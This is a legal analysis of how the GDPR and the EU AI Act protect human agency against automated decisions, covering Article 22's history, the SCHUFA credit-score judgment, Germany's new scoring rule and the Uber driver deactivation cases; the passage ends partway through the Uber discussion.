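# Human agency and self-determination under the GDPR and the EU AI Act: what the two laws protect and where they leave gaps

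## What the two laws mean by control, autonomy and oversight

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) and Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act, 2024) limit how companies and public bodies may use computers to evaluate people, make decisions about them and influence what they do. The GDPR covers the handling of personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. It gives rights to that person, called the data subject, and assigns most duties to the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. The AI Act assigns most duties to the provider and the deployer. The provider builds an AI system or commissions one, then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity.

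Neither law defines autonomy, the capacity to form and act on one's own choices without manipulation or domination. Both protect parts of it under other names, and those parts have separate histories. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A companion proposal to amend the GDPR, which the European Commission published in November 2025, is still pending.

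### The census judgment and control over data

The idea that people should decide about their own data became part of constitutional law in West Germany through a dispute about a census. The 1983 Census Act required residents to state their address, religious membership, main source of income, occupation, journey to work and, if they were tenants, their rent. Anyone who refused faced a fine. Section 9 of the Act also let officials compare the answers with the civil registers and correct the registers. It let statistical offices pass individual records, without names, to other authorities and municipalities.

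In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints from several groups of citizens. It combined two guarantees of the German constitution, free development of the personality and human dignity, and derived from them a right to "informational self-determination". This right gives people the power to decide, in principle, who may disclose and use data about them. BvD (2023), the German association of data protection officers, traces the phrase to a 1971 expert report by Wilhelm Steinmüller and colleagues. Data protection statutes also predated the judgment, starting with one in the state of Hesse in 1970, and the Court gave them what Garnett, in *Informational self-determination and the semantics of personality*, calls a constitutional foundation.

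The judges were concerned more with how data processing affects behaviour than with secrecy. Computers could keep facts indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them with other files into a nearly complete profile, while the person concerned had no adequate control over its accuracy or use. People who cannot tell who knows what about them become cautious. Someone who expects the authorities to record attendance at a political meeting may stay at home, which harms democratic life as well as that person. The Court therefore treated control over data as a condition of free action. It also reasoned that no piece of data is insignificant in itself, because linking can give a trivial fact a new meaning. The significance of data depends on the purpose and possible uses.

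The Court let the state ask nearly all its questions, on condition that the legislature added procedural safeguards, and it upheld transfers for scientific research. It struck down the comparison with the registers and the transfers to other authorities. The judges explained that the right is not absolute because personal information also "mirrors social reality" and cannot belong to one person alone. A legislature may restrict the right for an overriding public interest through a clear and proportionate statute with organisational safeguards.

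The GDPR contains a similar idea. Recital 7 states that "natural persons should have control of their own personal data", although recitals only guide interpretation and create no duties of their own. The fundamental right behind the GDPR, however, is the right to the *protection* of personal data, which recital 1 cites from Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 8 allows others to process the data if they do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or on another legitimate basis in law. A company can therefore process data without consent, for example by relying on a contract with the person, or on its own legitimate interests where the person's interests do not override them.

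A German court starts from the individual's power to decide and asks whether the state has justified an exception. Under the Charter, the question is whether the controller has met the conditions for processing, which can be lawful even if the individual decided nothing. The contrast is not absolute, since both rights yield to proportionate restrictions, as the German judges held and recital 4 of the GDPR also states. The GDPR also serves the free movement of data within the single market, which was not an aim in the census case. It binds private companies directly, whereas the Court in 1983 ruled only on what the state may demand of citizens.

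Other European law is closer to the German idea. The European Court of Human Rights reads the right to private life as giving people a form of informational self-determination (Häuselmann, 2024, *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI*). In 2016, France added to Article 1 of its data protection act (*Loi n° 78-17 du 6 janvier 1978*) a right of every person to decide on and control the uses of their data.

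Even with a strong right of this kind, a person can decide whether to click a like button but has hardly any way to decide what a model will infer from the click. Häuselmann gives examples of researchers predicting sexual orientation, religion and political views from Facebook likes, and finding markers of depression in Instagram photographs.

### From the French act of 1978 to Article 22

The rule on automated decisions developed separately, in France. In the 1970s a newspaper revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identifier, in a project called SAFARI, and the scandal led to the 1978 act. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, recounts that the government's bill barred courts and administrations from assessing human behaviour solely by automated processing, and that Parliament extended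 the bar to private decisions. Parliament also made the rule stricter for courts, so that a judge could not use an automated personality profile even as partial support for a decision.

Automated decisions of this sort barely existed at the time. The parliamentary report on the bill cited "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", but it conceded that human decisions are fallible too.

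Hardly any other country followed France until 1990, when the European Commission drafted a data protection directive that used the French wording almost unchanged, with no exceptions. The Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, which would suffer if powerful institutions decided solely on the basis of a "data shadow". This reason has little to do with secrecy or control over files. In 1992 the Commission added a concern about what psychologists call automation bias: because a machine's result looks objective and incontrovertible, an official might give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

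Parliament and Council then negotiated exceptions, and the outcome was Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, broke it down into four conditions, all of which had to hold:

- someone or something makes a decision;
- the decision has legal effects for the person or affects them significantly;
- it rests solely on automated processing;
- the data serve to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or performance at work.

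Bygrave had the most trouble with the word "solely". On a strict reading, the rule would cover no decisions, because a person wrote every program. He proposed treating a decision as solely automated when nobody actively exercises any real influence on the outcome, even if an official formally signs it. His test is an early form of what lawyers now call meaningful human involvement, which is review by someone with the authority, information and time to change the result. He also noted that a successful objection only required the controller to look critically at the criteria behind the decision, not to change them.

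The rule could have become much stricter when the EU replaced the directive. In 2014 the European Parliament voted for a text that barred profiling with significant effects from resting "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and required a human assessment with an explanation of the result. The final compromise dropped "predominantly" and kept the explanation only in a recital. Much of the later argument is about scores that a person glances at and then follows, which the word "predominantly" would have covered.

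### The four paragraphs of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR, the text now in force, has four paragraphs. In plain words:

1. A person has a right to be spared any decision that rests on automated processing alone, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This covers decisions that come out of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
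2. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.
3. Where the controller relies on the contract or on consent, it must provide safeguards. At a minimum the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.
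4. Decisions under these exceptions may not use especially sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must be in place in either case.

A legal effect might be the loss of a welfare benefit. The legislators' examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

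The minimum safeguards in the third paragraph do not apply to decisions that a statute authorises; the statute itself must provide safeguards for those. This probably explains why Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, tells the public only that safeguards "may include" human intervention. That wording is too weak for decisions based on a contract or consent.

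Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, judged Article 22 stronger on paper than its predecessor in the 1995 directive but doubted that it would change much in practice. Article 22 gives people an explicit right to contest a decision, and its text drops the condition about evaluating personal aspects. But it also allows automated decisions based on explicit consent, which the directive did not, and a person who needs a loan or a flat may not feel free to refuse consent.

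Scholars also disputed whether Article 22 is a right that someone has to invoke or a prohibition that applies automatically. Djeffal explains that if the rule takes effect only when a data subject complains, a controller may be tempted to break it and hope that nobody does. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA.

Djeffal's own, more ambitious reading starts from the requirement that controllers take "suitable measures" to protect all of a person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. He treats this as a duty to build those interests into the design of the system, with the right mix of measures depending on the case. A tax authority that explained its fraud filter to every taxpayer would help evaders get round it, so independent oversight might serve people better there than individual explanations. This flexibility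 leaves the person affected with fewer specific entitlements to rely on. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, likewise argue that the rules go beyond data management and extend constitutional principles to a society run partly by algorithms.

### How the AI Act is built

The AI Act looks more like product regulation than a charter of personal rights. Under Article 1, its aims are to improve the internal market, encourage innovation and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, but also to protect people's fundamental rights, health and safety to a high standard. The duties it imposes increase with the risk of the use, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page shows as a four-level pyramid.

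Nine banned practices are at the top. They include harmful manipulation and deception, the exploitation of vulnerabilities, social scoring, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, which the EU added in the July 2026 amendment, covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and applies from December 2026.

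High-risk systems are the tier below the banned practices. A system is high-risk if it serves a use the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing creditworthiness or deciding on access to public benefits. It is also high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, for instance as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep documentation and make human oversight possible, though the EU has postponed these duties through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

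The third level consists of transparency duties under Article 50, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. For example, a provider must make sure that people know they are talking to a chatbot, and a deployer must disclose a deepfake. The levels can overlap, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants may be both high-risk and subject to Article 50. Most other systems carry few or no specific duties. Separate rules cover providers of general-purpose models, which underlie many products.

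Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a bank uses it to fill vacancies. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The bank is normally also the controller of the applicants' data under the GDPR. The software company may never process that data, in which case it owes the applicants nothing under the GDPR. If the bank puts its own name on the high-risk system or substantially modifies it, the bank takes on the provider's obligations under Article 25 of the AI Act.

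*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six primary categories of actor in the Act's definitions, among them importers and distributors. None of these categories covers a rejected applicant. The Act applies to "affected persons" and gives them a few rights, but Article 3 does not define the term.

### Human agency and the machine's autonomy

The phrase "human agency and oversight" comes from ethics guidelines that experts appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. It was the first of the guidelines' seven non-binding principles for trustworthy AI. Agency meant that people should be able to make informed, autonomous decisions about AI systems, and the guidelines expressly linked it to the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Oversight meant that people can intervene in a system, monitor it or decide not to use it.

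Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* recounts how the EU later moved from guidelines to binding rules. Oversight became Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people can effectively monitor, override and stop a high-risk system. Under recital 73, the provider is to identify suitable measures before the system goes on the market. Agency got no article of its own, but the principle of human agency and oversight as a whole appears in recital 27, which repeats the experts' description of AI as a tool that serves people and respects "human dignity and personal autonomy".

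The AI Act's binding definitions use "autonomy" to describe machines. Article 3 says an AI system is designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 29 mentions human autonomy in discussing techniques that push people into decisions they would not otherwise make, but Article 5's ban on manipulation refers to distorted behaviour and an impaired ability to make an informed decision.

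EU digital laws typically leave autonomy unnamed or undefined. Gartner (2022), in *Regulatory Acknowledgment of Individual Autonomy in European Digital Legislation*, argues that legislators had long relied on the principle without naming it. According to Gartner, this changed with the Commission's 2022 proposal for the Data Act, which would forbid companies that receive a user's data to manipulate that user by "subverting or impairing their autonomy". The proposal did not define autonomy, and neither did the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which has similar language in its preamble.

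### Three things a law can protect

Gartner separates informational privacy, or freedom from intrusive collection and use of information, from mental privacy, or freedom from interference with a person's thinking and choosing. The history of Article 22 includes a third interest that fits neither category, which the Commission described in 1990 as taking part in decisions about oneself. A law can therefore protect three things: control over data, a say in decisions about oneself, and freedom from manipulation.

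A person can easily lose one of these and keep another. Suppose a woman applies for a loan through an app. If the lender buys her shopping history without her knowledge, she has lost control over her data, even if a careful employee then reads her file and approves the loan. If she willingly hands over every bank statement and software rejects her with nobody to hear her objection, she has kept control over her data but has no say in the decision. The app may also wear her down with countdown clocks and a hard-to-find cancel button until she borrows more than she wanted. Such designs can work the same way on every customer, without a profile of her or a decision about her, so neither data rights nor Article 22 of the GDPR offers much help.

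Human oversight under the AI Act fits this scheme only in part. The overseer works for the deployer and may correct an error that the applicant never hears about, which can protect her from a bad outcome without giving her any say in it. The GDPR gives her a right to human intervention that she can invoke herself, but only once she knows that the decision was automated.

| Law | Who | Right or duty | What it mainly protects |
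|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data subject | Right to access, correct, erase, transfer or object to the use of personal data, each under conditions | Control over data |
| GDPR | Data subject | Right to be spared solely automated decisions that have legal consequences or affect the person about as seriously; under the contract and consent exceptions, right to human intervention, to give a view and to contest | A say in decisions |
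| GDPR | Controller | Duty to have a legal basis, inform people and provide the safeguards in Article 22 | Control over data; a say in decisions |
| AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | Duty to design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Sound decisions; a say only indirectly |
| AI Act | Deployer of a high-risk system | Duty to assign oversight to competent people and, for many listed uses, to tell those affected that the system is in use | Sound decisions; a say in part |
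| AI Act | Affected person | Right to complain to a supervisory authority and, for certain high-risk decisions, to get an explanation from the deployer | A say in decisions |
| AI Act | Providers and deployers | Ban on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities | Freedom from manipulation |
| AI Act | Providers and deployers | Duty to disclose chatbots, deepfakes and certain other uses of AI | Freedom from manipulation, in part |

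## The SCHUFA credit score: when a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, but in consumer lending, a credit agency often calculates a score and a bank then grants or refuses the loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) had to decide whether the agency's score can itself be the decision.

### The refused loan

The agency in the case was SCHUFA, a private company that holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany. According to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, a briefing from the law firm PwC Legal, few people there take out a mortgage, rent a flat or sign a mobile phone contract without an enquiry to SCHUFA. The score is an estimate of how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. SCHUFA groups her with people who have similar characteristics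 and assumes that she will behave as they did. Her score therefore depends partly on how other people behaved, which she cannot control through her rights over her own data.

After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In October 2018 OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

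SCHUFA's defence has some plausibility, since the company lends no money, signs no loan contract and cannot stop a bank from ignoring the score. But the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and the Wiesbaden judges saw that OQ would be unable to get it if they accepted the defence. SCHUFA would not owe her the information because it would not count as having made a decision, and the bank did not have the information.

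The CJEU agreed that treating only the bank's final act as the decision would leave a gap in protection and create a risk of circumvention. The score calculation, which in practice determined the outcome, would fall outside Article 22 and its safeguards.

### Decision, automation and effect

The judges went through three conditions, all of which must hold.

**There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but the CJEU read it broadly because recital 71 says a decision "may include a measure" and Article 22 also covers acts that affect a person without changing her legal position. A calculated probability of repayment can therefore be a decision.

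**It must rest solely on automated processing.** This condition needed little argument, because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the Wiesbaden court had described the calculation as automated. The CJEU looked at how the score was produced and did not ask whether a bank employee later read the file. If the score itself is the decision, an employee's later involvement does not make it less automated.

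**The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though the bank, not SCHUFA, refused the loan.

Under the resulting rule, a credit agency makes an automated decision by producing a score if a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, pointed out that whether the score counts as a decision depends on a factual finding about how the bank behaves. If banks did not draw strongly on the score, the same calculation would fall outside Article 22.

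The judges assumed only for the sake of argument that the bank's own refusal might also fall under Article 22, and did not decide the question. Huertas tells banks that the ruling confirmed duties for them too if they rely substantially on the score. This is prudent advice, but it goes further than the judgment.

### Three lenders and one score

The CJEU gave no threshold for "draws strongly". At one point it also described the score as playing "a determining role", which sounds stricter.

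Suppose that SCHUFA sells the same score to three lenders and that each receives 100 applications, 20 of them from people who score below the cut-off. A lender that followed the score mechanically would refuse those 20 and approve the other 80. Lender A departs from that result in 1 application, lender B in 15 and lender C in 40.

Lender A is clearly covered because it refuses at least 19 of the 20 low scorers, which matches the Wiesbaden finding. A lender can override the score by approving a low scorer or by refusing a high scorer, and low scorers gain only from the approvals. Lender C overrides the score so often that it looks just as clearly exempt, but we can't tell from the number of overrides who benefits from them.

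| Lender | Departures per 100 applications | Low scorers refused, if departures favour them as far as possible | Low scorers refused, if every departure is a refused high scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| B | 15 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| C | 40 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Lender C might turn down 40 people with good scores because their income is too low, and never approve anyone with a bad score. A low scorer then has no better chance with C than with A. The Wiesbaden finding concerned what happens to applicants with an insufficient score, so on those facts C arguably draws strongly on the score, although it overrides half of the good ones. Lender B could be classified either way. If it approves 15 of the 20 low scorers, a bad score no longer leads to refusal in almost all cases. Yet B may charge those 15 people a higher interest rate because of their scores. The Wiesbaden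 court had noted that the score normally determines both whether and how a lender contracts, and counting approvals would not show the score's effect on the terms of the loan.

Agreeing with the score also does not prove that staff relied on it. An employee who studies payslips and debts first and looks at the score last may still agree with it 85 times out of 100, because all three reflect the same finances. A better test would be to hide the score from staff for a sample of applications and compare the results. The judgment does not require lenders to do this.

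The same SCHUFA score could therefore be a prohibited decision when it goes to A but only information when it goes to C. SCHUFA may not know how each customer uses the score, and an applicant is even less likely to know. Because the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, a cautious agency will treat every score as a decision and look for an exception that permits it.

### Why nobody has to object first

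A credit agency needs an exception in advance only if Article 22 is a prohibition. CIPL (2017), a data policy think tank with close ties to industry, read the word "right" in Article 22 literally and argued that the person has to invoke it. It said this reading fits the text, the legislative history and the GDPR's general approach of matching duties to risk, and warned that a ban would hold back machine learning and the services that depend on it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that Article 22 is a prohibition, according to Mireille Hildebrandt's 2022 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship.

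CIPL's reading allows a lender to automate all its refusals and involve an employee only for applicants who object, while the Board's reading requires the lender to have an exception before it processes the first application.

The CJEU sided with the Board in a single paragraph. It called Article 22(1) "a prohibition in principle" and held that nobody has to invoke a breach individually. It then read the exceptions together with recital 71, which says automated decisions "should be allowed" in the listed cases, and concluded that such decisions are lawful only in those cases. The structure of the article also supports reading it as a prohibition. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can already ask for human intervention. If Article 22(1) gave them only a right to ask for it, the exceptions would make little difference.

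The judges did not answer CIPL's argument from the word "right", which has some force. But the practical case for a prohibition is stronger, because someone who does not know that a score decided her application cannot object to it. A prohibition also lets an authority act without waiting for a complaint. In this case, however, the Hesse authority had rejected OQ's complaint, and the ruling came more than five years after the complaint was made.

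### Contract and statute

The contract exception applies if the automated decision is "necessary" for a contract between the person and "a data controller". A credit agency has no loan contract with the borrower, but it can argue that the bank's contract is enough because the bank is also a data controller. The CJEU did not rule on this.

Necessity is also hard to establish. Lenders can reasonably claim to need a forecast of repayment, but not necessarily an automated one, because employees can also assess creditworthiness, though more slowly and perhaps less consistently. A lender that promises small loans within minutes has a better case than a bank with loan officers in every branch. The pending GDPR reform would reword this exception.

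Article 22 leaves the safeguards for decisions authorised by statute to the statute itself. The CJEU used recital 71 to set the minimum. The statute must require sound statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. It must also give the person at least the rights that Article 22 guarantees for decisions based on contract or consent.

The statute must also respect the GDPR's general rules. For example, a national parliament cannot decide in advance for all cases whether a company's legitimate interests outweigh those of the person.

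Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act permitted the use of a score only if the data were demonstrably relevant, the method was scientifically recognised and the calculation did not rest on addresses alone. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because § 31 regulated the use of scores but not their production. The CJEU left that court to decide whether § 31 was compatible with EU law, but said that if it was not, SCHUFA had no legal basis and was automatically in breach of the prohibition.

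### Consent when refusal means no loan

Of the exceptions, explicit consent seems closest to self-determination, since the person herself permits the decision. How far it reflects her own choice depends on the consequences of refusing. The GDPR requires consent to be free, and under recital 42 it is not free if she cannot refuse without detriment. Consent must also be informed and specific. The law firm Allen & Overy, in *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, noted that this is a challenge when profiling relies on complex algorithms.

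A bank might let a borrower choose between an automated decision within five minutes and a review by an employee within three days, on the same terms. Her consent to the automated decision then shows that she prefers speed. If the bank offers no review by an employee, refusing consent ends her application. She can try another bank, but if most lenders use SCHUFA's score in the same way, she will face the same condition there, and her consent will show little more than that she needs the money.

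Many real offers will fall between these two. The manual route may exist but take six weeks or cost an extra percentage point of interest. The SCHUFA case was not about consent, so the judgment gives no guidance on how large such a penalty can be before consent is no longer freely given.

A serious counterargument is that nobody has a right to a loan, and people accept conditions in every contract they sign. A borrower with a spotless record gains by letting a lender see it, and a law that forbade this would also restrict her choices. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the report of the German parliament's legal affairs committee on a new scoring rule, records a version of this argument from the opposition party AfD. The party predicted that if the law keeps certain data out of scores, borrowers will consent to their use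 to get better terms.

The AfD meant this prediction as a criticism of the restrictions, but it also points to a weakness of consent. If applicants with good records volunteer their data, a lender may start to treat a refusal as a warning sign. That puts pressure on other applicants to consent, including those who have nothing to hide and simply value their privacy.

A borrower who agreed to an automated decision under pressure still has the safeguards of Article 22. She can express her view and contest the decision afterwards, but this only gives her a say if the reviewer has real power to change it.

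### Decisions in several stages

Two years before the judgment, Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, had examined how Article 22 works when a decision passes through several stages, some automated and some human. They found five complications:

- An organisation may have adequate human input overall and still leave some groups of people to the machine.
- It may be unclear which stage is "the decision".
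- An effect may count as significant because it could happen to someone, or only once it has happened.
- An early automated step may close off outcomes before a human becomes involved.
- Attention to the last step may hide how much the earlier ones matter.

They concluded that courts and regulators would struggle to find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic situations. Hildebrandt, writing in Jotwell, thought the focus on the final step was perhaps the most important of the five problems. An early automated step shapes the options of the person who makes the final decision, and automation bias adds to its influence. She gave the SCHUFA case, then pending, as an example of the gap.

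The CJEU has answered much of the question of when a credit score counts as a decision. It held that the score was itself a decision, made before the bank acted, because it largely determined the outcome. A bank can no longer take the score outside Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign the refusal.

The answer is weaker when the early step influences the result without nearly determining it. For example, a lender's software might sort applications into a fast queue and a slow one, with employees reviewing both. The software refuses nobody, but some people in the slow queue give up or lose the flat they wanted. An applicant would have to show that the lender draws strongly on the sorting, without a refusal rate as evidence.

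The judges did not expressly rule on whether an effect must actually occur, but their reasoning favours the view that a potential effect is enough. SCHUFA has to know whether it may calculate a score before any bank has reacted to it, so a test that depended on a bank's later refusal would not help SCHUFA.

A lender may examine middling scores carefully but let software reject the lowest ones. Whether to assess such a lender by its average applicant or by the group at risk is still an open question. The Wiesbaden court's finding happened to concern insufficient scores, which suggests looking at the group at risk. The CJEU did not state this as a rule, and lender C in the example above shows how much this matters.

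### Germany's new scoring rule

In February 2024, two months after the judgment, the German cabinet adopted a draft to replace § 31, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it. Parliament approved a largely similar § 37a on 17 April 2026 as part of a consumer credit act, which the law firm Noerr summarised in *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026). The new rule takes effect on 20 November 2026.

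§ 37a covers both the production and the use of scores, and so repairs the defect that the Wiesbaden judges saw in § 31. It creates an exception from the prohibition in Article 22, on conditions. Nobody may score minors, and a score may not draw on:

- especially sensitive data;
- age, sex or name;
- data from the use of social networks;
- payments into and out of bank accounts;
- addresses.

The old rule had allowed scores to use address data as long as they were not based exclusively on it. The Bundestag committee said that this gave too little weight to the risk of discrimination and that the word "exclusively" encouraged evasion.

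On request, whoever produces the score must disclose the data, the main weights and the recipients. The person scored may also contest a decision, give her view and have a human decide, but only against the company that took the decision. She may need an employee at SCHUFA to correct her score and another at the bank to approve her loan, because neither can do both.

The committee expects about 20,000 such challenges a year across roughly a dozen companies, which it calls a very rough estimate. It allows 15 minutes of staff time for each, including gathering the data and writing the reply. That may be enough to spot a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, but it leaves little time to consider an unusual personal history.

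The rest of the act may also lead lenders to rely less on the score. The official text, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), requires lenders to base their credit checks on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other circumstances. A bank that looked only at SCHUFA's score would struggle to meet this duty. However, the effort must be proportionate to the loan, and iff (2026), a Hamburg financial services research institute, notes that the act does not clearly define which information a lender must request. The score may therefore remain the main input for small loans.

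Industry was divided over § 37a. SCHUFA described the earlier draft as a secure legal framework in an entry in parliament's lobby register, *Umsetzung der Transparenzanforderungen gewährleisten* (2024). Its support is understandable, since a statutory exception spares it from depending on the consent of millions of people. Its competitor CRIF called parts of that draft contrary to EU law in *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024). Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, argued that the later version still failed to create legal certainty and objected to the complete ban on address data.

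Critics of § 37a can cite the judgment because the CJEU held that member states may not add their own rules to the GDPR's general conditions for processing on the basis of consent, contract or legitimate interests. The committee replies that § 37a only attaches safeguards to an exception from Article 22 and does not authorise any processing.

If that is right, § 37a has the same uncertain scope as the judgment, because Germany can legislate under the exception only for decisions that Article 22 covers. A lender that does not draw strongly on a score might therefore argue that the ban on address data does not apply to it. The statute does not define "draws strongly".

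### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026, before parliament had voted. According to Huertas, it uses 12 criteria instead of about 250, and adds up points to a maximum of 999 so that people can recalculate the result. Someone with no record of payment problems gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has settled a debt gets 100, rising to 152 after two years. While a debt remains unsettled, SCHUFA calculates no score. Enquiries within 28 days now count as one, so comparing several loan offers no longer lowers the score further.

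Huertas lists the consumer's age among the 12 criteria, but SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name do not affect the score, according to the consumer finance site Biallo (2026). This disagreement matters legally because § 37a bars the use of age.

People can also see more easily what SCHUFA holds about them. It used to show consumers a general score that differed from the ones it sold to banks and shops. Consumers and companies now see the same score, and a free account shows it along with the underlying data. More than 900,000 new users registered with SCHUFA and its subsidiary bonify within about five weeks of the launch, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*. SCHUFA has also cut the storage period for some settled debts from 36 months to 18.

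These changes strengthen people's control over their data more than their say in decisions. A borrower who knows her points can correct an error or close a credit card she does not need, but the bank may follow the score as closely as before. The new model replaces six industry-specific scores with one, so a low score can now count against her with a bank, a phone company and an online shop. Only about a quarter of the companies that used the industry scores had switched by March 2026, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028.

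According to SCHUFA, its new formula left 83 percent of consumers in the same score class, moved 9 percent to a better one and moved 8 percent to a worse one. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, evaluated cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. Some reported marked drops in their scores although they had not changed their behaviour. These complaints cannot show how common such drops are, but they are consistent with the 8 percent SCHUFA reports, since a new formula can lower a score by itself.

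### Later questions for the Court

On the day of the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU also decided a related case on how long credit agencies may keep insolvency data. Germany's public register deletes these entries after six months, but SCHUFA had kept them for up to three years. The Court rejected the longer storage, and SCHUFA now deletes the entries after six months.

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the CJEU addressed what explanation people can demand of an automated credit assessment. In September 2025, the Regional Court in Lübeck asked the CJEU whether companies may send their customers' data to credit agencies in bulk without consent, according to a document of the Bavarian state parliament (Bayerischer Landtag). If the answer is no, agencies could lose much of the data they use to calculate scores, regardless of how lenders use those scores.

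## Dismissed drivers and scored jobseekers: when human involvement is real

In the SCHUFA case, one company calculated the score and another refused the loan. Often a single organisation does both. Its software flags or sorts people, and its employees look at the result before it takes effect. If the employees play a real part in the decision, it is not solely automated and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply.

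Courts in Amsterdam and Vienna have had to decide what counts as real human involvement in a decision. In Amsterdam, drivers sued Uber for shutting them out of its app over alleged fraud. In Vienna, the employment service fought a ban on an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. Both organisations argued that their staff made the decisions. The courts rejected this argument from Uber but eventually accepted it from the employment service.

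### The regulators' test

The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the Uber and Ola rulings, explains that the guidelines require more than symbolic human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data and have a real influence on the result. An employee who routinely applies the software's output has no such influence, even with full power to depart from it.

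A company can prove its reviewers' authority and competence with job descriptions and training records. It is harder to prove that reviewers consider all the relevant data and influence results, because that depends on how they handle actual cases. The guidelines therefore ask controllers to record, in their data protection impact assessment, how far people are involved and at what stage.

Having the power and competence to take the final decision may not be enough, according to *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, an analysis of later decisions by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The analysis draws on disputes about exam-monitoring software at a Portuguese university and gun applicants in the Netherlands, and on an early stage of the Austrian jobseeker case. It concludes that reviewers also need clear instructions or training on when to follow the system's recommendation and when not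 to. An employee who is allowed to override a score but doesn't know what it leaves out will seldom have a reason to do so.

### Uber's risk team in Krakow

Drivers for the ride-hailing apps Uber and Ola, most of them from the United Kingdom, took both companies to court in Amsterdam with the help of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). They wanted to know what data the companies held on them and how the algorithms worked. The district court ruled on three cases in March 2021. It ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) note that no Dutch court had recognised such a right before. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided all three cases on 4 April 2023.

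One of them concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Uber had sent each driver a message accusing them of fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, only one of the four messages gave any details of the alleged fraud. Uber told all four drivers that its decision was final, and they lost a significant part of their income.

Uber replied that software had only produced a signal of possible fraud, and that one or more members of its risk team in Krakow had then investigated each case manually. According to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*, the judges found that Uber had failed to show that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers. Uber also gave no examples or figures of cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and temporary block, then based its decision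 on that conversation. BDK Advokati report that the court therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated.

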